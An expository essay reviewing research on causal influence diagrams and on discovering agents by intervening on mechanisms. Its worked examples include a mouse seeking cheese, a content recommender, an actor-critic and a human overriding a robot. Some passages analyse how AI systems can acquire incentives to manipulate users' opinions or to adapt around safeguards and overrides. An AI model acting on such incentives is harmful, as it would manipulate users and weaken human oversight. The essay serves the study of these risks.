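1. Remove any observation that cannot help the decision. Once the model knows the high school, gender adds nothing about the grade, so the arrow from gender to the prediction goes.
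2. Look for a directed path from the variable of interest to the decision. Race leads to high school, which leads to the prediction, so a path remains.

Everitt and colleagues call the result a response incentive, which a variable has if every optimal policy would respond to a change in it. The diagram therefore allows an incentive to treat applicants differently by race but rules one out for gender. The incentive can arise even though nobody programmed the model to use race and it never receives race as an input. Hiding the high school from the model removes the path and therefore the incentive.

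A second kind of incentive, the instrumental control incentive, matters more for safety. An agent has this incentive on a variable X if it can gain utility by influencing X. Everitt and colleagues proved that a single-decision diagram permits the incentive exactly when it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. Without such a path, the incentive is impossible whatever the equations are. If there is a path, some choice of equations would produce the incentive, but the real ones may not. The method is therefore most definite when it rules out an incentive, which is also the result safety researchers would most like to rely on.

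That finding depends on the nodes being labelled correctly. In the example of the firm, arrows run from price to sales and from sales to profit. A modeller who believes that a till sets the price will draw all three as ordinary events, so there is no decision upstream of sales and no incentive to control them. A modeller who knows about the firm will mark price as a decision and profit as a utility, which puts sales on a path between the two. Both diagrams have the same arrows, and the theorem is correct for each, but the first modeller has applied it to the wrong diagram and will conclude that nobody is trying to influence the customers.

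Everitt and colleagues acknowledged that their method requires the modeller to know the causal relationships, but they thought a system's designer often does, because many of the arrows follow from design choices. This is a fair defence for a single model trained on a stated objective, such as the grade predictor. It is weaker for systems with several learning parts, where it may not be obvious which parts pursue their own goals. Kenton and colleagues report that in 2019 Paul Christiano privately questioned whether these diagrams were reliable, because a reasonable-looking diagram of one such system, known as actor-critic, left out an agent. They also found that a diagram of a content recommender, which Everitt and colleagues had used to argue that a design was safe, could be interpreted in a second way under which the design was not safe.

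They responded by getting the labels from experiments on mechanisms instead of from the modeller's judgement. Ryan Carey, who had helped develop the diagrams, doubted that this removes the judgement altogether. In a comment on Kenton and colleagues' summary of their work, he pointed out that someone still has to decide what counts as a policy, and asked whether a spinal reflex would. Tom Everitt, who co-wrote both papers, replied that a reflex would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision made by evolution. He agreed that the method relies on dividing the variables into events and mechanisms, but argued that in a repeated game the division follows from the events alone.

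## 2022: finding agents by intervening on mechanisms

Kenton and colleagues propose experiments in which the experimenter changes how one part of a system works, lets the rest adapt, and records which rules have changed. If a part's rule changes for the sake of an effect further downstream, that part is a decision and the effect is a utility. The method uses graphs that Hammond and colleagues designed for games whose players are already known.

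### Games with decision rules in the graph

A game graph is a causal influence diagram for one or more agents. It records which agent each decision and utility belongs to, and all other variables are chance events. When Hammond and colleagues add mechanism variables to such a graph, the arrows between mechanisms point only to decision rules, because only the agents adapt.

The model also has to specify how players pick their rules, so Hammond and colleagues give each decision a "rationality relation", which lists the rules a player might adopt for each setting of the other mechanisms. Each list has at least one rule, and several if the player is indifferent between them. If each player has one decision and the lists contain exactly the rules that maximise expected utility, the game's Nash equilibria are the combinations in which each player's rule is on their list, given the other players'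 rules. A looser list could include every rule within some margin ε of the best.

An arrow runs from a mechanism to a decision rule only if changing that mechanism alone can change the player's list. In one of the paper's examples, a worker decides whether to go to university, and a firm's hiring system sees the degree but not whether the worker is hard-working or lazy, which are equally likely. Getting the job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and going to university subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away. Once the hiring rule is fixed, changing the firm's payoffs gives the worker no reason to choose differently, so the graph has an arrow to the worker's rule from the hiring rule but not from the firm's payoffs.

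In one equilibrium of this game, everyone goes to university and the firm hires only graduates. The worker's expected payoff is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. Now suppose that a lottery decides who goes, with even odds. There are two cases:

- If the firm set its rule before the lottery and knows nothing about it, it still hires only graduates. The worker expects ½ × 3.5 + ½ × 0 = 1.75.
- If the firm knows about the lottery when it sets its rule, it realises that a degree now carries no information. Hiring brings it ½ × 3 − ½ × 2 = 0.5 on average and rejecting costs it 0.5, so it hires everyone. The worker expects 5 − ½ × 1.5 = 4.25.

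Hammond and colleagues report the figure of 4.25, and the 1.75 can be calculated from their payoffs. They call the change that the firm knows about a pre-policy intervention and the other a post-policy intervention. These correspond to mechanism and object-level interventions, respectively.

### A mouse and a wind-up toy

Kenton and colleagues start without the labels and ask whether experiments can recover them. In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches its chosen side with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. Its final position is X. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if not.

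If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,

and if it goes left, with probability 0.30. In general, going right is better than going left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is positive when p and q are both above ½ or both below it. A mouse that has learned how the room works therefore always goes right.

A wind-up toy that always heads right (an example not in Kenton and colleagues' paper) would get the same results as the mouse in this room. It would end up on the right in 75% of episodes and reach the cheese in 70%. Even a million episodes of each would not help anyone tell them apart.

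Experiments within a single episode don't distinguish the two systems either. If the experimenter turns them both to the left at the start, each reaches the cheese with probability 0.30. If the experimenter puts them both on the left square, the probability is 0.10. Taking away the cheese doesn't affect which way either has already gone. Once the mouse's decision rule is fixed, the two systems have the same equations for D, X and U and the same noise, so any object-level intervention changes both models in the same way. Counterfactual questions about an episode, such as whether the cheese would have been within reach without a slip, also have the same answers for both.

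The difference appears if the experimenter changes q to 0.1 in every episode and gives the mouse time to find out. The mouse switches to the left and still gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The toy carries on to the right and drops to 0.30. Reversing the ice has a similar effect:

| p (goes where it chose) | q (cheese on the right) | Mouse | Toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | right, 0.70 | right, 0.70 |
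| 0.75 | 0.1 | left, 0.70 | right, 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | left, 0.70 | right, 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | right, 0.70 | right, 0.70 |

The last row shows why it is important to vary one mechanism at a time. An experimenter who moved the cheese and reversed the ice at the same time would see no change in the mouse's behaviour and might mistake the mouse for a toy.

### Terminal edges

Kenton and colleagues use a mechanised structural causal model, which pairs each object-level variable V with exactly one mechanism variable, Ṽ. The model doesn't label any variable as a decision or a utility. The object-level part of the graph has no cycles, but the mechanisms may form cycles, as when two firms each set their prices in response to the other's pricing rule.

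The mouse's graph has arrows into the decision rule D̃ from both X̃ (the ice) and Ũ (the placement of the cheese), because the mouse adapts to changes in either. But the mouse cares about the ice only because slipping affects whether it gets the cheese, so the graph needs to distinguish what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means.

Kenton and colleagues do this by cutting connections. A structural mechanism intervention on V changes Ṽ so that V no longer depends on its object-level causes:

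P(V | parents of V, do(Ṽ = ṽ)) = P(V | do(Ṽ = ṽ)).

For example, the experimenter could install a dispenser that gives the mouse cheese in half of all episodes, wherever it ends up. This is a mechanism intervention, so the mouse has time to learn that its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese.

An arrow from W̃ to Ṽ is a terminal edge if it meets two conditions:

- Ṽ still responds to W̃ after the experimenter has stopped W from affecting anything further downstream.
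- Ṽ no longer responds to W̃ after the experimenter has stopped V from affecting anything downstream.

The arrow from the ice to the mouse's rule fails the condition about W. With the dispenser in place, both directions are equally good however slippery the floor is, so the mouse stops adapting to the ice. The arrow from the cheese to the mouse's rule meets both conditions. U has no effects, so cutting them changes nothing and the mouse still responds to Ũ. To cut D's effects, the experimenter could toss a coin to decide which side to carry the mouse to, whichever way it set off. The mouse would then have no reason to change direction when the cheese moved.

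The condition about V is needed because a rule can change for reasons unrelated to its effects. Suppose the toy rolls downhill, and the cheese is so heavy that it gradually bends the floor down towards the side where it usually lies. When the cheese moves to the left, the toy starts to roll left and reaches the cheese in 70% of episodes. So far it behaves like the mouse. But if a coin toss decides where the toy ends up, it still sets off towards the cheese's usual side, so its response to the cheese does not depend on getting there. The arrow from Ũ to the toy's rule exists but is not terminal. The toy also does not respond to changes in the ice, which is easier to check. If the experimenter reverses the ice and leaves the cheese on the right, the mouse goes left but the toy still rolls right.

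### From experiments to a labelled graph

Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into two algorithms. The first produces a mechanised causal graph with its terminal edges marked, in four steps:

1. Take two variables, W and V, of either kind. Hold all the others fixed, vary W, and see whether the distribution of V changes. If it does for any setting of the other variables, draw an arrow from W to V. Repeat this for every ordered pair. Kenton and colleagues call this leave-one-out discovery, because the experimenter controls everything except V.
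2. Check that each object-level variable has exactly one arrow from a mechanism and that no arrow runs from an object-level variable to a mechanism. Otherwise, report an error.
3. For each arrow between mechanisms, W̃ → Ṽ, cut W off from its effects, hold the remaining mechanisms fixed and vary W̃. If Ṽ still changes for some setting, mark the arrow as terminal.
4. For each arrow, cut V off from its effects and vary W̃ again. If Ṽ still changes, remove the mark.

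The other algorithm uses this graph to label the variables. If a terminal edge runs from W̃ to Ṽ, V is a decision and W is a utility. A variable whose mechanism has no terminal edges is a chance variable. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal edges connect their mechanisms, directly or through other mechanisms. The result is a game graph with the original object-level arrows.

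The algorithm draws arrows for seven of the 30 ordered pairs formed by the six variables in the mouse's room. Two are between events, D → X and X → U. Three run from each mechanism to its own variable, and two run from X̃ and Ũ to D̃. There is no arrow from D to U, because once the experimenter has fixed the mouse's position, its choice makes no difference to whether it gets the cheese. The algorithm has to try many settings, or it could miss the arrow from X̃ to D̃. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the mouse doesn't respond to the ice, so testing only that setting would miss the arrow. Ũ → D̃ is the only terminal edge, so D is a decision, U is its utility and X is a chance event. The ordinary toy has no arrows between mechanisms, so the algorithm finds no agent and returns a plain causal graph.

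The error check in step 2 matters for agents that learn quickly. One commenter on Kenton and colleagues' summary objected that people can change their policy after a single event, and that others may expect them to. A mouse that got an electric shock on the right-hand square might never go right again. The shock would then have changed its decision rule, so the model would contain an arrow from an object-level variable to a mechanism, and the algorithm would reject it. To avoid this, the modeller can treat the shock as the start of a new regime, or model the learning itself as a series of events. The commenter also argued that a mechanism nobody can set or observe separately exists only in the modeller's imagination. Kenton and colleagues do require a clear procedure for measuring and setting every mechanism, so this objection applies to using the method on systems that lack such a procedure,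 not to the mathematics.

### Five assumptions and a theorem

The algorithms find a decision under fairly modest conditions. The model must include its utility, or something on the way to it, and the agent must care enough about that variable to adapt. There must also be mechanism interventions that change the agent's best policy and that it can learn about. Under these conditions alone, however, the algorithms may also label things as decisions that are not. To guarantee a completely correct game graph, Kenton and colleagues make five assumptions:

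1. If we link each decision to the utilities of the same agent that it affects, without passing through another of that agent's utilities, every connected group belongs to a single agent and has at least one decision and one utility.
2. After any mechanism intervention, every agent chooses the best response in every situation it might face, including situations that never arise in practice.
3. When several rules are equally good, the agent always picks the same one, following a fixed order of preference.
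4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can give any variable any deterministic rule for responding to its causes.

Kenton and colleagues consider the assumption about groups the most restrictive. It excludes agents that share a utility, as in assistance games, and agents whose choices benefit them only through other people's expectations. For example, a landlord might have a known policy of evicting tenants who pay late. The policy brings in rent because tenants respond to it, but the rent is not downstream of the eviction itself. The algorithm would therefore label the eviction and the rent as chance events and fail to identify the landlord as an agent.

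Theorem 1 states that if a system satisfies all five assumptions, the two algorithms recover its true game graph. To prove that the algorithms find every decision, Kenton and colleagues construct an experiment with a decision D and one of the same agent's utilities, U, downstream of it. They set the mechanisms along the path between them so that each variable copies the one before it and U is 1 for one choice and 0 for the other. The agent makes the choice that gives 1. They then reverse the last step, so that the other choice gives 1. The agent has to switch, so there is an arrow from Ũ to D̃, and it remains when U is cut off from its own effects. If D is cut off from its effects instead, every decision rule is equally good, and an agent that breaks ties consistently has no reason to switch. The arrow is therefore terminal. In the mouse example, the experiment ensures that the mouse never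 slips and moves the cheese from always right to always left.

Only a utility can have an outgoing terminal edge to a decision. If any other variable is cut off from its effects and the remaining mechanisms are held fixed, changing that variable's mechanism doesn't change anyone's expected utility, so no agent responds. The grouping into agents is correct because each terminal edge reverses a link between a decision and a utility, and by assumption each connected group of these links belongs to one agent.

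The proof that the algorithms label nothing else as a decision is much shorter, because it follows directly from the assumption that only decisions have incoming terminal edges. The toy on the bending floor could break this assumption. If the experimenter cuts the toy off from its effects by lifting it off the floor and placing it by coin toss, its wheels may spin to the right, because the slope no longer acts on them. Its response to the cheese then disappears, just as the mouse's does, and the algorithm labels the toy an agent. The theorem doesn't cover such a system, so an experimenter would have to notice the problem some other way.

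Best responses are also a strong assumption for real animals and learning systems. Suppose the mouse accepts any rule within 0.5 of the best, as Hammond and colleagues' looser lists allow. When q falls to 0.1, going right is only 0.40 worse than going left, so the mouse may not switch. If the experimenter also removes the slip and always puts the cheese on the left, going right is 1 worse, and the mouse has to switch. A failure to adapt to a small change is therefore weak evidence that something is not an agent.

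The 2022 abstract describes an algorithm "for discovering agents from empirical data". *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) qualifies this claim, adding that the algorithm works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

A third algorithm converts a game graph back into a mechanised one. For each decision D and each other variable V, it adds an imaginary extra cause to V. It then uses the graph to check whether that cause could still make a difference to the agent's utilities downstream of D, once D and everything the agent observed are known. If so, it draws an arrow from Ṽ to D̃. The arrow is terminal if V is one of the agent's utilities and D can affect it without going through another of them. (The printed listing leaves out the check that V is a utility. Taken literally, it would make the arrow from the ice to the mouse's rule terminal.)

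Under the five assumptions, converting a game graph into a mechanised graph and back returns the original. Starting from a mechanised graph also works, but only if every mechanism with an incoming arrow has at least one terminal incoming arrow. In the bending floor example, the arrow from the cheese to the toy's direction is not terminal. A game graph cannot represent that arrow, so the conversion loses it.

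### The number of experiments

Leave-one-out discovery requires many experiments. With n object-level variables there are 2n variables in all and 2n(2n − 1) ordered pairs, so the number of pairs grows with the square of n. The number of settings grows much faster, because if every variable has k possible values, there are k^(2n−1) ways to fix everything except V. Trying them all for each V takes 2n × k^(2n−1) experiments, which is more than ten million for ten object-level variables and two values per variable.

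Mechanisms usually have more than two values. A yes-or-no variable with m yes-or-no causes has 2^(2^m) possible deterministic rules, which is 4 for one cause and 65,536 for four. In the mouse's room, D̃ has two such rules and X̃ and Ũ have four each, so the full search takes 640 experiments. The search can stop as soon as it finds an effect, so confirming an arrow is often quick, but ruling one out requires trying every setting. Experiments on mechanisms are also slow, because after each change the experimenter has to let the mouse relearn and watch many episodes to measure its new rule.

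In practice, testing the mouse takes far fewer experiments. If we accept that single episodes don't change the mouse's rule, only the 4 × 4 combinations of rules for the ice and the cheese matter. Moving the cheese once distinguishes the mouse from the ordinary toy, and one more experiment with the coin toss distinguishes it from the toy on the bending floor.

Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient discovery algorithms exist, but they usually require further assumptions. One common assumption, called faithfulness, is that variables with a causal connection also show a statistical one. Agents are likely to violate it. For example, when the ice reverses and p falls from 0.75 to 0.25, the mouse reverses its choice and still ends up on the right in 75% of episodes. Anyone who looked only at where the mouse ended up would conclude that the ice had no effect on its position.

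Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, developed a method that allows for this kind of cancellation, which they expect to be common in biological and engineered control systems. They intervene on each variable and record what changes. To test whether an effect is direct, they fix enough of the variables in between to block every indirect path, then intervene again. If κ is the largest number of variables they need to fix for any pair without a direct arrow, the method recovers the graph with a number of interventions that grows with the square of the number of variables, each acting on at most κ + 1 variables. In the mouse's graph κ is 1, so intervening on two variables at a time would be enough.

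These reductions also depend on each intervention visibly changing any effect that it can reach by only one path, whereas leave-one-out discovery searches every setting for a change. Mazaheri and colleagues also assume a graph with no cycles and no hidden common causes. The mouse's graph meets both conditions, but the graph of two competing firms that respond to each other's pricing rules has a cycle, so the method doesn't cover many systems with several agents.

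### When a passive record is enough

Kenton and colleagues assume that experimental data are available and leave to future work the question of when agents can be discovered by observation alone. The mouse and the toy suggest part of the answer. After the mouse has finished learning, the probability of any record from its room depends only on its current rule and on p and q. The toy has the same rule, so each possible record is as probable for the toy as for the mouse. How the mouse would act under other values of p and q doesn't affect these probabilities. Data from a single regime, collected after learning has settled, therefore can't distinguish two systems that act alike in that regime. Object-level experiments can't distinguish them either, because they don't change the regime.

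A record from before learning has settled may be more informative. Kenton and colleagues describe a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. If we draw two rounds separately, the rule for choosing in the second round depends on the option chosen and the reward received in the first. If we then leave out the first round's events, we get an arrow from the reward mechanism to the later rule, and merging the two rounds gives the usual mechanised graph. The arrow between mechanisms summarises many small effects of past events on later choices, which an observer can see while they last. A young mouse that has just found cheese on the right may be more likely to go right next time, while the toy's direction never depends on the last episode. Once the mouse always goes right, its behaviour provides no more of this evidence.

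An observer can see the difference without an experiment if the record spans several regimes. Suppose the household moves its cheese board from the right of the kitchen to the left for its own convenience, and a camera records 100 episodes before the move and 100 after it. The toy goes right in all 200 episodes. The mouse goes right until the move, keeps missing the cheese for a while and then goes left. The observer doesn't need to be told about the move, because whoever ended up on the right found cheese there 90% of the time before it and only 10% of the time afterwards.

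A record like this is enough only if the best rule differs between the regimes and the mouse has time to learn. If the ice had reversed on the same day, going right would still have been best, and the record would have shown nothing. Nothing else can have changed the mouse's or the toy's direction at the same time, either. For example, the household might move the cheese every winter, when the cold makes a faulty toy pull to the left. An experimenter can rule this out by choosing the dates at random. A passive observer needs a record with several changes at different times of year, or has to know how the toy works.

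Even a good passive record may show that a system adapts without showing what goal the adaptation serves. In the earlier example, the firm changed its pricing rule when its customers became more sensitive to price. That is evidence of an agent, but it is equally consistent with a firm that wants profit and one that wants high sales for their own sake. To tell these apart, an observer would need a period in which sales had no effect on profit, for example because a government guaranteed the firm a fixed profit whatever it sold. If the firm still adjusted its prices to its customers, sales would be one of its utilities. An experimenter can create such a period, but a passive observer needs the record to happen to include one.

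## 2022 to 2023: what the test says about particular systems

Kenton and colleagues applied their test to half a dozen systems besides the mouse, including a content recommender and a common design for reinforcement learning. They analyzed models of these systems rather than running experiments. For each one, they wrote down the variables, reasoned about how each rule would change if another rule changed, and worked out which labels the algorithms would give. The cases can show what the definition implies and where someone has drawn a diagram wrongly, but they are not evidence of how any real product behaves.

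### Thermostats and frozen policies

An installed thermostat fails the test, because it doesn't adapt when its heater starts to cool the room. Kenton and colleagues conclude that it passes if the system includes its designers, because they would probably have built it with the opposite rule if they had known that the heater would cool the room.

In the graph, the switch affects the temperature, which affects the customer's comfort. The important arrow runs from the mechanism that sets the temperature to the thermostat's rule. It is present if the heater changes before the thermostat is designed and absent if the heater changes after installation. The same approach distinguishes a rock that happens to fit a pipe from a plug that an engineer cut to fit it, because the engineer would have cut a wider plug for a wider pipe.

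The same issue arises in reinforcement learning, where a training program adjusts a policy by trial and error to earn more reward. Developers often freeze the policy before using it. Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy. A policy trained in the mouse's room and then frozen would behave like the wind-up toy. If the cheese moved to the left, the policy's success rate would fall from 70% to 30% and stay there until its developers retrained it.

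Some frozen policies, however, can adapt without any change by their developers. A policy with a memory might follow a fixed rule of heading for the side where the cheese was last time. While the cheese is usually on the right, this policy heads right in 90% of episodes and finds the cheese with probability 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.66. Once the cheese is usually on the left, the policy soon heads left in 90% of episodes, and its success rate is again 0.66. MacDermott and colleagues make a related point about language models, which can learn some things from a prompt.

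They also suggest measuring adaptation on different timescales. A person who notices the cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve warmer fur. On this view, a thermostat doesn't adapt within an hour but does adapt over a cycle of product design. This is more useful than a single yes or no. Predicting whether a deployed system will find a way around a new safeguard requires knowing how it adapts over hours or days, while finding out where its goal came from requires looking at its training. A frozen policy that fails the test can still be dangerous, because it will keep doing what it learned in training as long as the environment stays roughly the same.

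### A recommender that uses a model of its user

One worry about content recommenders is that they may push users towards extreme views, because such users are easier to predict and so easier to serve with content they will click on. To address this, Everitt and colleagues had proposed, in their work on incentives, a recommender that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of the user's actual clicks.

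The graph has five variables. The user's initial opinion, H₁, affects the model, M. The recommender sees M and chooses content, D, which affects the user's later opinion, H₂. The recommender's utility, U, is the predicted number of clicks, which depends on M and D. There is no arrow from H₂ to U, so the content cannot affect the utility through the later opinion. Everitt and colleagues concluded that the recommender had no incentive to control how the user's opinion changed.

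Kenton and colleagues noted that, in practice, developers often fit the prediction to data about past users. If people in general started reacting differently to content, the data would change, and so would the fitted prediction and then the recommender's policy. The mechanised graph therefore has an arrow from H̃₂ to Ũ, as well as the terminal edge from Ũ to D̃. These two edges form a path from the way people's opinions change (H̃₂) to the rule for choosing content (D̃).

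Suppose a calm post gets 5 clicks from a moderate user. An angry post converts a share h of moderate users to an extreme view. Those users then click 9 times, and the rest click 3 times. A model fitted to past data predicts 9h + 3(1 − h) = 3 + 6h clicks for the angry post. If h is 0.5, that is 6 clicks, so the recommender shows angry posts. If users become harder to sway and h falls to 0.2, the prediction falls to 4.2, and the recommender switches to calm ones.

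The recommender never observes anyone's later opinion. If an experimenter changed one user's opinion by hand, the prediction for that user would stay the same, which is why the game graph has no arrow from H₂ to U. But the policy still depends on how easily people are swayed. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as goal-directed influence on users, and the numbers support them. If posts stopped changing opinions and the developers refitted the prediction, angry posts would get only 3 predicted clicks and the recommender would stop showing them. (Whether a user influenced in this way can still consent to the service is a separate question.)

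Everitt and colleagues' conclusion is correct if the developers instead predict clicks by assuming that the user's opinion stays the same. The angry post then gets 3 predicted clicks whatever h is, the arrow from H̃₂ to Ũ disappears, and the recommender always chooses the calm post. Kenton and colleagues thought that Everitt and colleagues probably had something like this in mind. But both recommenders have the same game graph, so nobody can tell from the graph which one is safe.

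The game graph leaves out the arrow into Ũ because that arrow is not terminal, as in the example of the toy on the bending floor. Kenton and colleagues concluded that analysts can trust incentive analysis based on game graphs only when no mechanism other than a decision rule has incoming arrows. This is a serious restriction because many systems contain a part fitted to data about people.

### The actor and the critic

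In actor-critic reinforcement learning, an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. In Kenton and colleagues' one-step version, the actor's choice A affects the state S, which determines the reward R. The critic produces Q, a list with a predicted reward for every action, and Y = Q(A) is the prediction for the action taken. The actor maximizes Y, while the critic maximizes its utility W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when Y matches the reward.

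The diagram behind Paul Christiano's doubt in 2019 marks Q as a decision and W as a utility, but treats the actor's choice as a chance event. The only path from Q to W then goes through Y. Neither the state nor the reward is on this path, so by Everitt and colleagues' criterion the system has no incentive to influence either. In practice it clearly does, since it learns to reach states that bring high rewards.

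Suppose that going left brings a reward of 2 and going right brings 5. The critic's list is (2, 5), and the actor goes right. Now the environment changes so that going right leads to a state with a reward of only 1. The experimenter can study the effect in three ways:

- Hold the critic's list at (2, 5). The actor still goes right, so there is no arrow from S̃ to Ã.
- Hold the actor's rule at "go right". The critic lowers its prediction for that action from 5 to 1, so there is an arrow from S̃ to Q̃.
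- Let both adapt. The list becomes (2, 1), and the actor turns left.

The actor therefore responds to the state only through the critic's rule. The arrow from S̃ to Q̃ is not terminal, because the critic would ignore the state if the reward no longer depended on it. The terminal edges run from Ỹ to Ã and from W̃ to Q̃. Nothing connects these two edges, so the algorithm finds two agents, an actor with utility Y and a critic with utility W.

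This explains what was wrong with the diagram, but it isn't enough to show what the system has an incentive to do. Everitt and colleagues' criterion covers only a single agent. Kenton and colleagues said that a new concept of incentives was needed for several agents, one that captures the joint influence of actor and critic on the state and the reward. They also drew a coarser graph, in which one agent chooses A to maximise R. In that graph the criterion gives the expected answer, that the system has an incentive to control both S and R. They gave no argument for treating the pair as one agent. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) later supplied one in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, by proving that the coarser model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one.

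The coarser graph assumes that the critic makes good predictions even for actions the actor rarely takes. Suppose again that going left brings 2 and going right brings 1, but the actor has always gone right and the critic rates the untried left at 0. The critic perfectly predicts the reward for going right, and the actor takes the action the critic rates higher. Neither can do better by changing only its own rule, so this is an equilibrium of the two-agent game, although a single agent maximising R would go left. In practice, developers avoid this by making the actor explore.

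A commenter on Kenton and colleagues' summary preferred a single agent for a different reason. The commenter saw the critic as part of how the actor arrives at its rule, and so not as a separate decision-maker. This reasonably describes the textbook algorithm, but an engineer who wants to know what would happen with a different critic needs the more detailed graph.

The recommender from the previous example has much the same structure as the actor-critic, although Kenton and colleagues do not compare the two. The fitted click prediction corresponds to the critic, the content to the actor's choice, and users' later opinions to the state. If the modeller adds variables for the fitted predictor and for its error, the predictor becomes a decision with accuracy as its utility. The arrow from H̃₂ then leads to a decision rule, just as the arrow from S̃ leads to the critic's rule. The original diagram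 of the recommender thus left out an agent, as Christiano's diagram of the actor-critic did.

### Two agents merged and one missed

Kenton and colleagues also give two examples where their algorithms produce the wrong game graph. Both break the assumption that each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to exactly one agent.

One example is an assistance game, a model of a robot helping a human. The human knows their own preference, θ, but the robot can learn about it only by watching what the human does. Each makes two decisions, and all four affect their shared utility, U. Terminal edges therefore run from Ũ to all four decision rules. Since the algorithm assigns connected decisions to the same agent, it treats the human and the robot as one agent.

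Kenton and colleagues think the mechanised graph is correct here and the mistake comes from the step that groups decisions into agents. They suggest that a condition called sufficient recall might help. An agent has sufficient recall if the arrows among its own decision rules form no cycle. Suppose the human wants either tea or coffee and presses a red or a blue button, and the robot then brings a drink. The robot's best response to red depends on which drink the human uses red for, and the human's best choice of button depends on how the robot will respond, so the arrows between their decision rules form a cycle. A single agent that remembered its own preference would bring the right drink whichever button was pressed. A cycle would therefore be a sign that the decisions belong to two agents with different information.

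This repair would not cover every case. If the robot could also see θ, it could bring the right drink without knowing the human's rule for the buttons, so the cycle would disappear and the human and the robot would again look like one agent. But a robot with its own utility variable would count as a separate agent even if its utility nearly always agreed with the human's. The result therefore depends on whether the modeller includes one utility variable or two, and a small difference in the robot's goal can reverse it. This is a significant weakness for anyone who wants to know whether the human or the robot made a decision.

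In the other example, the algorithm misses an agent. The first agent makes decision A and the second makes decision B. A affects the second agent's utility, but the first agent's utility depends on B and is not downstream of A. The landlord with a known policy of evicting late payers is like the first agent. Suppose a tenant saves 800 by not paying and loses 1,000 by being evicted. The tenant pays if the landlord always evicts tenants who don't pay, and keeps the money if the landlord never evicts anyone, so the eviction policy is worth 800 a month to the landlord.

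The algorithm cannot detect this because it holds the tenant's rule fixed while looking for arrows into the landlord's rule. Evictions then have no effect on the rent, so the landlord has no reason to change policy when the rent changes. Kenton and colleagues point out that the landlord's rule does affect the rent, by changing the tenant's rule, but that their assumptions exclude agents who plan on this basis. They leave open which systems learn to plan this way.

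For safety, missing the landlord is a worse mistake than merging the human and the robot. A system could strongly influence what others do through a known policy of retaliation, and the algorithm would overlook it. An experimenter could still find some evidence of agency by letting the tenant adapt as well. If the government guaranteed the rent, a landlord who found evictions troublesome would probably stop evicting tenants. But an experiment that lets both rules change cannot show which one responded directly.

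### Why agents violate independent causal mechanisms

All these cases depend on arrows between mechanisms, which much of causal machine learning assumes do not exist. Under the principle of independent causal mechanisms, changing one mechanism does not change any other, and knowing one gives no information about the others. In the standard example, countries differ in how much high ground they have, but the physical law that relates altitude to temperature is the same everywhere. Researchers use this principle to build models that keep working when conditions change.

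Neither claim holds for the firm in the earlier example. Its pricing rule, p = 50/b + c/2, changes whenever customers' price sensitivity b does. Anyone who learns that the firm follows p = 25 + c/2 can infer that b = 2 without observing any customers.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that the principle fails for any decision rule and for any mechanism relevant to that rule. They expect it to fail for sociological data and for data that reinforcement learning systems produce during training. They hope their algorithm can find the arrows that violate the principle, so that researchers can keep using the principle where it holds. Finding those arrows seems feasible for a training run in software, where mechanisms are easy to change, but it is much harder for a society, where an experimenter can rarely change how people respond and then wait for everyone else to adapt.

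Dependence between mechanisms is not enough to identify an agent. The recommender's click prediction depends on how users respond to content, but in the original graph it is a utility, not a decision. The theorem therefore needs the weaker assumption that only decisions have incoming terminal edges. Other mechanisms may still depend on one another, as long as the dependence does not look like a response chosen for its effects.

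### Ryan Carey's objection

In every case above, someone first decided which variables were events and which were mechanisms. Carey, commenting on Kenton and colleagues' summary with the example of the spinal reflex, questioned whether this decision has an objective basis. He also raised a problem with what the arrows between mechanisms stand for. An action's consequences come after it, so they cannot cause the policy that produced it, and the policy must respond to something that represents them, such as a belief. Carey asked whether an ant that decides to fight represents a desire to save its queen, and how accurate its belief about the coming battle must be to count. He doubted that these questions have right answers. In his view, the definition was clear but mainly showed how hard it is to identify agents.

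The examples in "Discovering Agents" give him some support. In one, a human may override a robot's decisions. Suppose the robot can choose a route worth 10, which the human blocks with probability r, or an open route worth 6. The robot should switch to the open route when r passes 0.4, so there is an arrow from the override mechanism to the robot's decision rule. An earlier diagram by Langlois and Everitt had placed the robot's policy among the events. Kenton and colleagues note that a reader could take this to mean that the robot sees each override before it acts, when it only knows how overrides generally work. Everitt worked on both papers, so even an expert in these diagrams can draw a mechanism as an event. The commenter who preferred a one-agent critic made a similar complaint about the recommender, arguing that the model of the user is a mechanism variable drawn as an event.

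Everitt gave the same answer for the ant as for the reflex, but he wanted to distinguish such cases from "proper agents", which can adapt without evolving again. He thought humans would qualify but ants probably would not quite. He referred Carey to the bandit example and its repeated rounds for how to separate events from mechanisms.

The test requires only that a system's decision rule change when an experimenter changes a mechanism and gives the system a way to find out, so nobody has to look for a belief or other representation inside an ant. But the experimenter has to choose how the system finds out. A person can adapt after hearing one sentence, a mouse may need many episodes, and a line of ants may need many generations.

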